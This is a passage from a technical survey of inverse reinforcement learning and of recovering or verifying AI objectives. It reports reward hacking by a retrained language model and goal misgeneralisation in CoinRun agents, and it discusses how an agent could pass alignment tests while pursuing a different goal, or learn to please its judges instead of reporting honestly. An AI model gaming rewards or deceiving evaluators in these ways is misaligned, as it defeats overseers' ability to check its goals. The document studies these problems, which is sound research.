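samples. Doubling the number of actions doubles this bound, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by eight. Halving the permitted error quadruples it. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it, unless the investigator demands such extreme confidence that log(1/δ) dominates. If the transition probabilities are the same at every time step, H² replaces H³.

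With the constants Metelli and colleagues give, the bound is about 7 million samples for 100 states, four actions, episodes of 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence. It falls to about 700,000 if the transition probabilities do not change over time. Sampling every state, action and time step equally often comes within logarithmic factors of the bound. So in the worst case, choosing the samples cleverly gains little, whereas choosing the mazes helped in Amin and Singh's experiment.

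All these samples are for learning the environment, since this version of the bound assumes that the investigator already knows the agent's policy. A psychologist who built the maze would need none of them. But an investigator who has to estimate the transition probabilities can misread an agent's motives because of a tiny error. Suppose one action leads to room A 50.1% of the time and otherwise to room B, while another leads to each room equally often. If an agent prefers the first action and rewards depend only on the room, the agent likes A better. An investigator who estimates the 50.1% as 49.9% will conclude that it likes B better.

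Metelli and colleagues show that this fragility comes from requiring rewards to depend only on the state. Without this requirement, a small error in the transition probabilities produces only a small error in the feasible set. The requirement removes most of the effects of potential shaping, but it can make the feasible set much more sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities.

The investigator also has to observe the agent. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that the number of observations needed to estimate the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even when rewards and transitions are linear in a limited set of known features. If the state of a language model is its prompt, as Bou and colleagues assume, an evaluator can observe at most a tiny fraction of the states, so what the evaluator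 learns from one prompt has to carry over to others.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the agent's noise has a known form. If the model is correct and actions have deterministic results, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the number of states. For the same error, a reward function with 20 features requires about twice as many demonstrations as one with 10, and halving the typical error requires four times as many.

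This measure of error gives little importance to errors in weights that barely affect the agent's behaviour, so a small total does not mean that every weight is accurate. The theorem also requires every change in the weights to affect behaviour at least a little.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) allow continuous states and learn from one long record of an agent's behaviour. They use a least-squares rule to pick one of the reward functions that fit, then prove how quickly an estimate approaches it as the record grows. A longer record makes the estimate more precise but does not rule out the other reward functions.

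When several agents interact, each one's policy is part of the others' environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies an agent that responds to another's policy, and finds that the responding agent's exact reward can be impossible to recover from observations of one fixed pair of policies. The paper therefore seeks a reward function that predicts approximately the same responses.

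### Checking a reward function without recovering it

Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know whether an agent's objectives agree with a reward function chosen in advance. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call an agent exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward function. They look for the shortest test that can show this, which they compare to a driving test that any agent could take.

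The basic method assumes that the agent is rational and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same k features. The tester works out which inequalities the agent's weights must satisfy so that every policy optimal for the agent is also optimal for the tester, then discards the redundant ones. The inequalities are strict, which excludes an agent that is indifferent to everything. The tester can use the same list for every agent, and the number of queries depends on what the tester can ask.

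| What the tester can obtain | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| The agent's reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k |
| Its values for chosen states and actions | At most k(m + 1), if an action can lead to at most m states |
| Its preferences between trajectories | A number that grows with the logarithm of the precision |
| Its whole policy in environments built for the test | 2, for approximate alignment |
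| Individual actions sampled from its policy | No finite number gives certainty |

In small problems the tests can be very short. Brown and colleagues describe an island where the agent should reach a goal quickly and stay out of the water. Two questions are enough to test this. The first is whether the agent would rather go to the goal than keep walking, and the second is whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

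In a driving simulation, the tester's own reward function first had to be inferred from preferences. With a simulated human, one test reached perfect accuracy with only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in finding out what the tester wants before anyone tests the agent.

The two-environment test covers every environment with the same states and reward function, whereas Amin and Singh's method for recovering the rewards needed 21 environments in the earlier example. The gambles from the binary search show why two can be enough. Suppose the tester's reward function gives a state a reward of 0.7. One environment offers the agent a 69% chance of the best state, which it should refuse, and the other offers a 71% chance, which it should accept. The tester does the same for every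 other state, with chances just below and just above that state's reward. An agent that makes all the right choices must have nearly the same reward function as the tester's, unless it is indifferent to everything and passes by luck.

Small differences in reward can add up over time. Brown and colleagues prove that if the recovered reward function differs from the true one by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, where γ is the discount factor, the agent's total discounted reward falls short of the best possible by at most ε. If γ is 0.9 and the two functions agree to within 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.2, compared with a total of 10 for staying in the best state forever.

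Verification takes fewer environments because the tester already has a candidate reward function and only has to look for places where the agent's differs from it. If the agent fails, the tester learns some of the states where the two differ, but would still need the longer search to recover the agent's reward function in full.

The result in the last row of the table is the only one that does not require a rational agent. Brown and colleagues prove this result with an agent that picks actions at random, which has some chance of giving the right answer however many times the tester asks. The short tests avoid this problem because a rational agent's choices in one place reveal a reward function that also governs its choices elsewhere. The preference test still depends on honest answers, because an agent that knew the tester's reward function could answer every question correctly but act on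 a different one.

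## When the agent's decision procedure is also unknown

The methods for recovering a reward function have so far assumed that the investigator knows the agent's planner. But no theory specifies a planner the way geometry specifies a camera's projection. An investigator cannot learn anything about the agent's goals without assuming something about its planner.

### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

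Armstrong and Mindermann give their investigator every advantage. The investigator knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, and only has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R such that

p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns the same policy for every reward function. A mouse that always goes right may therefore want to be in the left chamber, because its planner may send it right whatever it wants.

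Three trivial explanations exist for every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, a term unrelated here to degenerate configurations of tracked points.

| Planner | Reward function | The mouse that always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and goes right anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other | Enjoys going right for its own sake |
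| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other | Hates going right and always does what it hates |

Closing a door helped to separate mice with different rewards when the planner was known, but it is much less useful here. A greedy mouse with a reward for going right should push at the closed door forever. If the real mouse turns back instead, that explanation fails, but the investigator can keep the greedy planner and change the reward to one for going right when the door is open and left when it is closed. All three degenerate pairs fit the policy, however many environments it covers.

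Some false pairs of planner and reward function predict the result of every experiment as well as the true pair does, so they never need to be revised afterward. For any planner p, define the negated planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p combined with −R gives the same policy as p combined with R, because the minus signs cancel. For example, a rational mouse that likes the right chamber behaves the same in every possible maze as a mouse that dislikes the right chamber and picks whichever plan brings the least reward.

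This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. For every policy a helper could follow, there is a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour and under which the helper's shortfall is at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward function.

A free planner leaves the entire reward function undetermined, much as a camera that could have any projection function would let any arrangement of points produce any picture. Projective reconstruction is less ambiguous. Its matrix H cancels out in every image, like the minus signs here, but the reconstruction still shows which points lie on the same wall, even when every lens setting is free.

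Even an investigator who knows the form of the planner can have too many unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts them for a noisily rational agent whose discount factor and beliefs about the environment are unknown. With three chambers and two actions, there are 22 unknowns, but the agent's behaviour supplies only three choice probabilities. Even if the discount factor and beliefs are known, a reward function equal to the logarithm of each choice probability fits the behaviour perfectly. A mouse that goes right 88% of the time would get a reward of −0.13 for going right and −2.12 for going left. These rewards only restate what the mouse did and can give wrong predictions once the environment changes.

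### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Many explanations fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that preference would exclude the degenerate pairs. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair that explains the policy also provides a program for the policy: produce p and R, then apply p to R. The extra instruction is short, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
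2. A short instruction also turns a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, the instruction is to give a reward of 1 to whatever action the program chooses. The degenerate pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy.

Suppose the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits to describe and each extra instruction takes 20. The degenerate pairs then take at most 10,040 bits. Suppose also that the true pair, which correctly describes the agent's desires and mistakes, takes 10,500 bits. If each additional bit halves a pair's probability, every degenerate pair is at least 2⁴⁶⁰ times as probable as the true one. The negated version of the true pair needs only an added instruction to flip both signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes what the agent wants from the exact opposite.

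The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the extra instructions are short, and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem. This gap in the proof doesn't help an investigator much, because the instructions are short in ordinary programming languages, and designing a language that favours the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

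Their claim that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones is weaker, because it is a conjecture and their evidence is about people. A full account of a person's planner has to give the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number affect how much someone will pay, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice in an experiment was rational. An account that matches human judgement would have to settle all this, and the behaviour alone does not.

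An artificial agent could be simpler. A chess program that searches ahead for winning positions consists of a planner and a reward function, and that pair may be the shortest description of its moves. The true pair would then be among the simplest. The degenerate pairs would be only slightly more complex, since each could contain the chess program as its description of the policy. Simplicity would therefore barely distinguish them, and the difference of a few bits would depend on the description language. Nobody knows how close a large neural network is to this case.

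Changing the measure of simplicity does not remove the problem either. Counting running time penalises the greedy pair, whose planner reruns the whole policy to check each action, but the indifferent pair does not repeat work in this way. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is so simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it allows mixtures that use one pair in some states and another in the rest.

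### Bringing in knowledge about the planner

People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation does not supply, which they call normative assumptions. An investigator can at least state these openly so that others can dispute them. One modest assumption is that the agent does better than chance at getting what it wants. This excludes the negated mouse, which always gets the worst result available. It does not exclude the mouse that enjoys going right for its own sake. To exclude that mouse, an investigator could assume that reward depends on the chamber the mouse reaches, not on its movements.

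Researchers usually assume a limited family of planners, much as a camera solver models lens distortion with one or two numbers. Skalse and Abate mention methods for agents that avoid risk and for agents that discount hyperbolically, and so change their minds as a reward gets closer. They also cite an experiment with several models from behavioural psychology, in which more accurate models of the planner led to more accurate inferred rewards.

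Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks whose goals are known, much as a camera is calibrated by photographing a checkerboard. A psychologist could put food in one chamber, watch how a hungry mouse looks for it, and use the mouse's mistakes to work out its planner before studying the mouse in mazes without food. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 study which learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps met significant practical difficulties. The approach also requires that the planner stay the same when the goal changes, and that the first goal really be known. A psychologist can be fairly sure that a hungry mouse wants food, but an AI system given an instruction may not have the goal of carrying it out.

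A limit on how badly an agent performs can help identify rewards even without a model of the agent's mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal agent with others that fall short by no more than a known amount. Suppose a state offers two actions, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1. The optimal agent chooses action 1, so r₁ is at least r₂, which leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards. If another agent chooses action 2 and loses at most 0.2, then r₁ − r₂ is at most 0.2, which leaves 18% of all possible pairs.

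The additional agent adds information only if it acts differently from the optimal one and there is a tight limit on how much worse it does. Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing drivers of varying skill. The limit is hard to set because it applies to losses under a reward function that nobody knows yet. But a racing team can estimate the limit from lap times because the team already knows that the drivers want to go fast.

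Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. Alice is playing poker and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing as though he has those cards. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his confidence is justified. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Examining her decision procedure would distinguish them, because in the first case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she is likely to win, while in the second she judges them from Bob's behaviour and calls if she is likely to lose. But this only works if the investigator knows what each variable in the procedure represents, and the variables inside a neural network are not labelled.

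### The effect of a slightly wrong planner

Any planner an investigator assumes is likely to be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless when the investigator has unlimited data. An error passes their weaker test if the inferred reward function makes the same policies optimal as the true one, and passes the stricter test if that function also ranks all the other policies correctly.

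An investigator who assumes perfect optimality may fail even the weaker test if that assumption is at all wrong. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is safer. Suppose a mouse takes its best action 90% of the time in every chamber, however much is at stake. The Boltzmann model would wrongly imply that the stakes are the same in every chamber, but it would identify the best actions. It would also identify them for any other agent that takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. To pass the stricter test, the model can be wrong only about the value of β, which measures how consistently the agent chooses.

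None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even on the weaker test. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct value does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. In 2022 they had thought that it presumably would give one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. The inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

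The three chambers show how this can happen. Suppose the mouse earns 1 for every step that ends in the right chamber and has a discount factor of 0.51, while the psychologist assumes 0.5. One reward function that fits under this assumption is a shaped version of the true one, with a potential of −200 in the left chamber and 0 elsewhere. It gives 200 for leaving the left chamber, 100 for staying there and −100 for entering it. For a mouse that starts on the left, the total discounted rewards are:

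| Discount factor | Go to the right chamber and stay | Stay in the left chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (assumed) | 201 | 200 |
| 0.51 (true) | 201.04 | 204.08 |

At 0.5, the mouse should go right, as the real mouse does. At 0.51, an agent with the inferred rewards would stay in the left chamber and return to it from either of the other two, so an error of 0.01 reverses the apparent preference.

Errors in observing the behaviour can be just as damaging. Two noisily rational mice that barely care where they are, but prefer opposite chambers, might go right 50.1% and 49.9% of the time. A tiny measurement error is enough to make an observer mistake one mouse for the other, although their reward functions are at the maximum distance from each other.

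These are worst cases, and rewards of 200 that hide a preference worth 1 are contrived. An error of 0.001 would need potentials about ten times as large. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of the bad cases, provided the true one remains among them. In the example, requiring rewards to depend only on the chamber reached would be enough. The theorems show that an accurate planner does not guarantee accurate rewards, but they do not show how often a slightly wrong planner causes a large error in practice.

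### Recovering what an agent knows

An investigator who already knows the agent's goal can instead use its behaviour to learn about the environment or the agent's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred what they believe about their chances with each direction of serve.

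In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a tester can recover a world model, meaning an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent. The tester gives the agent a series of either-or goals and records which alternative it pursues.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that is easy to follow. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with a probability of 0.7, which the tester does not know. The tester asks a robot to make the hatch open either exactly six times in ten pulls or exactly seven times. Each alternative requires a different first action, so that action reveals the robot's choice. The tester asks the same question about every pair of consecutive numbers from zero or one to nine or ten. A robot that chooses well picks the larger number until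 the pair is seven or eight, when it picks seven. This switch puts the probability between 7/11 and 8/11, or about 0.64 and 0.73, with a midpoint of about 0.68.

The accuracy depends on two numbers. The depth n is the number of sub-goals the agent can complete in sequence, and the failure rate δ says how far it falls short: its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

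√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a failure rate below 0.5, Lu and colleagues prove a limit of

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limits are:

| Depth of goals | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.027 |

The limit from Lu and colleagues is much better for short goals, but it never falls below 0.026 in this example. The other limit keeps shrinking as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if it can pursue long enough goals.

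Both results assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent is competent at the tester's goals, rather than that it uses a particular planner. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the competence assumption excludes indifferent and anti-greedy agents, which would fail at those goals.

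We can't infer the transition probability from an agent's choices just because the agent is competent at immediate goals. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that always makes the best choice for the next step, whatever that probability is, so its choices give no information about it.

Few real agents are competent at everything. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent follows a fixed rule without memory and is not optimal, then for any chosen success rate, there is a sufficiently long goal at which the agent falls below that rate. But the proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence at only a small set of goals, and their method also worked when agents fell short of that. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the average error of the recovered world model was low and fell roughly in proportion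 to 1/√n.

Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their procedure checks whether the transition's true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so the tester must already know that probability. Testing the agent's knowledge this way is easier than recovering it, much as verifying a reward function is easier than recovering one.

None of this reveals the agent's own objectives. A robot that pursues whatever goal the tester sets shows what it knows about levers and hatches, but not what it would do with them if nobody set a goal.

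### Systems without a stable objective

An investigator looking for a reward function can usually find one, even for a system that has no goals. Representation theorems in decision theory show that an agent whose choices obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximising some utility function, given some beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that picks every action at random.

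A sensible first step is therefore to measure goal-directedness, meaning how much better a reward function predicts the behaviour than chance does. This can be measured in bits per choice. If a mouse chooses between left and right at random, no reward function predicts its choices better than a coin toss, and the score is 0. If it goes right 88% of the time and a reward function predicts exactly that frequency, the score is 0.47 bits. If a reward function predicts every choice with certainty, the score is 1 bit.

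If the investigator allows a reward for rolling right, that reward predicts the behavior of a wind-up toy that always rolls right. A useful measure therefore has to attach rewards to outcomes and test the predictions in environments that weren't used to choose the reward function. Suppose a mouse and the toy both go to the chamber at the right end of a row, and the psychologist then moves that chamber, with its bedding and smell, to the left end. The toy still rolls right, while a mouse that wanted the chamber goes left. A reward for being in that chamber predicts the mouse's behavior in both layouts but the toy's only in the first. The result still depends on what counts as an outcome, since a mouse that liked the location and didn't care about the bedding would also go right.

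A system's objectives can also change. For example, a mouse might seek the right chamber every morning and the left one every afternoon. If the psychologist pools all the observations and assumes that the mouse is optimal, only reward functions that value all three chambers equally satisfy the inequalities. The psychologist has already excluded those by assuming that the mouse wants something, so the feasible set is empty, which is at least a warning. The noisily rational model gives no such warning. If the mouse goes right half the time in each chamber overall, the model fits these frequencies perfectly with equal rewards, even though the mouse strongly prefers the right chamber in the morning and the left one in the afternoon.

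Analyzing the morning and afternoon separately would reveal both preferences. The psychologist could also make the time of day part of the state, so that a single reward function covers both. If an AI system's aims vary with the wording of its instructions, an evaluator could likewise make the wording part of the state. But each addition brings more unknowns, and with enough of them the reward function can again be just a description of what the system did.

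## Recovering objectives from trained models

Researchers who apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models usually start with a model whose training reward they know, so that they can check the inferred reward against it. This is much easier than inferring an unfamiliar model's objective, because they know what kind of objective to look for and have a copy of the model from before the training.

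### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Bou and colleagues trained language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text. A separate classifier scored each reply for toxicity, and reinforcement learning rewarded low scores. For each prompt, they then collected one short reply from the trained model and one from the baseline, the same model before this training.

The language model's own internal states, averaged over a reply, supply a list of numbers φ(o) that describes the reply o. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ(o), and the method has to find the weights θ. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons. If o⁺ is the trained model's reply and o⁻ the baseline's, the probability of preferring o⁺ is

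1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

where α is a fixed constant. Nobody actually chose between the two replies. The method simply counts the trained model's reply as the preferred one.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, derive a reason why this can work. Reinforcement learning on language models normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the baseline. If training reaches its optimum, the trained model writes reply o with probability

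π(o) = π₀(o) exp(R(o)/β) / Z

where π₀(o) is the baseline's probability, R is the training reward and Z is a constant that depends only on the prompt. Now take one reply from each model, in unknown order. The odds that the first came from the trained model are exp((R(o₁) − R(o₂))/β), because Z and the baseline probabilities cancel. A program that learns to tell the two models' replies apart therefore also learns how much they differ in reward.

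Because of this cancellation, the method recovers only what the training changed. Suppose the baseline already tended to recommend one brand of shoes, and the detoxification didn't change this. Both models then recommend the brand equally often, so the ratio between them is 1 and the inferred reward for recommending it is zero. An auditor who wants to find a hidden objective therefore needs a baseline that lacks it.

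### Growing certainty about a wrong answer

Bou and colleagues use the data to update a probability distribution over the weights. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is like the feasible set, except that it makes weights more or less probable instead of keeping them or ruling them out. They split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution occupies less volume.

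For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 after fitting in one round and −897 after five. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the inferred reward favoured the trained model's reply, was 76% after one round and 75% after five. Bou and colleagues conclude that the extra rounds made the reward far more identifiable, even though accuracy barely changed.

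This model's internal state has 2,048 numbers. If each has its own weight, a fall of 701 in the log-determinant means that the standard deviation of a typical weight shrank by only about 16%. Small reductions in many dimensions multiply into an enormous reduction in volume, as they did for the 100 states in Amin and Singh's guarantee. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether a set of pairs arrives all at once or in five parts, so the gap between −196 and −897 must come either from additional data or from approximations in the calculation.

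A shrinking posterior is also weak evidence that the answer is right. When the approximate posterior that Bou and colleagues use has fully converged, the variance of each weight obeys

1/new variance = 1/old variance + α² Σ p(1 − p)(Δφ)²

The sum runs over the pairs in the round, Δφ is the difference between the two replies in that feature, p is the predicted probability, and p(1 − p) is averaged over the posterior. No term in the sum can be negative, so every round must narrow the range of every weight whose feature varies, even if a coin toss decides which reply is labelled as the trained model's. The posterior from a converged fit of this kind therefore cannot widen, although Bou and colleagues treat widening as a sign of conflicting data.

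With the wrong features, more data can make an auditor more certain of a wrong objective. Suppose a detoxified model also happens to write shorter replies, so that its reply is the shorter one in 75% of pairs, and the only feature is which reply is shorter. With α = 1 and a feature difference of 1 or −1, the best-fitting weight is log 3, or about 1.10. Its standard deviation is 0.23 after 100 pairs and 0.023 after 10,000. The auditor becomes almost certain that the model's objective is brevity, while accuracy stays at 75%. The unmodelled lens distortion had the same effect on the estimated distance.

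The likelihood can also be wrong. The formula treats each pair as independent evidence. If the 10,000 pairs came from 100 prompts, each reworded 100 times without changing which reply was shorter, the standard deviation should still be 0.23, but the formula would give 0.023.

Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive and that poor features can hide the structure of a task. They also tested whether the posterior can warn of unreliable results by inserting irrelevant keywords as markers and trying to identify the affected replies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection performance was 0.56 to 0.58 using the toxicity classifier's score, 0.63 to 0.71 using the average inferred reward, and 0.86 to 0.88 using the variance of the inferred reward.

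The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with the distance between a reply's features and those in the training data. The formula nearly guarantees this. For a weighted sum, the variance of the reward is the sum of each squared feature multiplied by the variance of its weight, and that sum is a kind of distance from the average reply. An auditor can use the variance to flag unusual text, but it would give no warning in the example of the short replies, where the text is ordinary and the interpretation is wrong.

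### Retraining with the inferred reward

A more demanding test is to retrain the baseline with the inferred reward. Reinforcement learning searches for replies that score highly, including replies unlike any in the data, so it tends to expose mistakes that comparing existing replies would miss.

When Bou and colleagues trained the model with the reward from the first round, it learned to produce meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. With the rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it had under the original classifier. This test is better evidence than the log-determinant because it could have failed.

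The method also worked on a second task, in which the training reward scored helpfulness. Accuracy on pairs was about 73% for both the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, whereas on toxicity the results had been somewhat better for the larger model.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows how much ambiguity can remain. The researchers looked for a reward that scores non-toxic text above toxic text by the widest possible margin. The resulting rewards correctly classified 84% of test sentences for a model with 70 million parameters and 89% for one with 410 million.

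Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these performed about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But an auditor who wants to know which reward function the model has still faces the problem that several perform about equally well.

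Retraining gave mixed evidence. The table shows how often the models produced toxic text.

| Stage | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After training with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After training with the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| After training with a reward inferred from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

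The match for the larger model is weak evidence of recovery, because the original training had hardly changed that model. The recovered rewards also agreed with the human toxicity labels slightly better than the original reward did. That is good for a toxicity filter but odd for a reconstruction, since a faithful copy would repeat the original reward's mistakes.

Beigi and colleagues compared their reconstructions with the original more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of five known reward models, then inferred the reward by learning to distinguish the trained model's reply from four baseline replies. The inferred and original rewards ranked replies similarly, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. New models trained on the inferred rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the models they were meant to reproduce, where 50% would mean a judge could not tell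 them apart.

They also report that raising the number of pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 increased the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and that further pairs added little. Enlarging the reward network stopped helping at about 100 million parameters, so they suspected that the limit was the information in the pairs.

They aim to find reward hacking, such as padding a reply because the reward model favours long ones. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activations as a sum of a few features that are easier to interpret, breaks the inferred reward into parts. The program then looks for parts that contribute unusually heavily to replies already known to be hacked. For padded replies, it found 22 such features, which fell into four groups, including needless restatement and unnecessary caveats. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the method scored 0.86 to 0.91 at distinguishing hacked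 from normal replies.

This diagnosis needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. Beigi and colleagues point out that someone must already have some idea of what the hacking looks like, which makes the method less useful against a kind nobody has anticipated.

In all three studies, the researchers recovered a narrow reward that they had chosen themselves, and the model differed from its baseline mainly because of that reward. The studies show that behaviour can contain enough information to approximate such a reward. But even an exact copy of the training reward may not describe the goal a model learned from it.

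### Two goals that fit every training level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave early demonstrations of this with small game-playing agents. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so getting the coin and going right took the same moves. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

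Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They compare it to Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, where two reward functions agree in every environment tried so far. The levels varied a great deal in obstacles and enemies but not in the one respect that would have distinguished the two goals, which makes them a degenerate configuration in camera calibration terms.

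A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 such levels. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent was not seeking out the coin, and the difference could be due to its greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

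Later experiments suggest that a little variety is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from a substitute. About 1% was enough in one kind of maze, but in the other two, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%.

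A theorem in the same paper shows why levels that separate two goals can fail to rule out the wrong one when they are rare. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1, and only 1% of levels separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible score, it can stop with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the agent to learn.

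Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese in a maze, such a method favours levels where ignoring it lowers the score a lot. This resembles Amin and Singh's greedy choice of mazes. The strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 was informative at first, but it required calculating the best possible score exactly. With estimated scores, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze.

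An evaluator who thinks of moving the coin can discover in a few levels that an agent is ignoring it, but needs further probes to find out what the agent is pursuing instead. The CoinRun agents might have been heading right, or looking for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

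But the agent had a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The two components had learned different substitutes for the same goal, so an auditor who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Sometimes developers can't build a level that would distinguish two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, but the system may be able to infer it. Its goal might be to report its own best estimate, or to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are correct throughout training, a system with either goal earns full marks.

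Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. The proof gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong. Unlike in CoinRun, developers cannot simply add training cases in which the two goals require different behaviour, because their own judgement is mistaken in those cases and their feedback would favour the wrong answer. They would need another kind of information, such as readings from a sunshine recorder or evidence from inside the system.

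### Asking a model what it prefers

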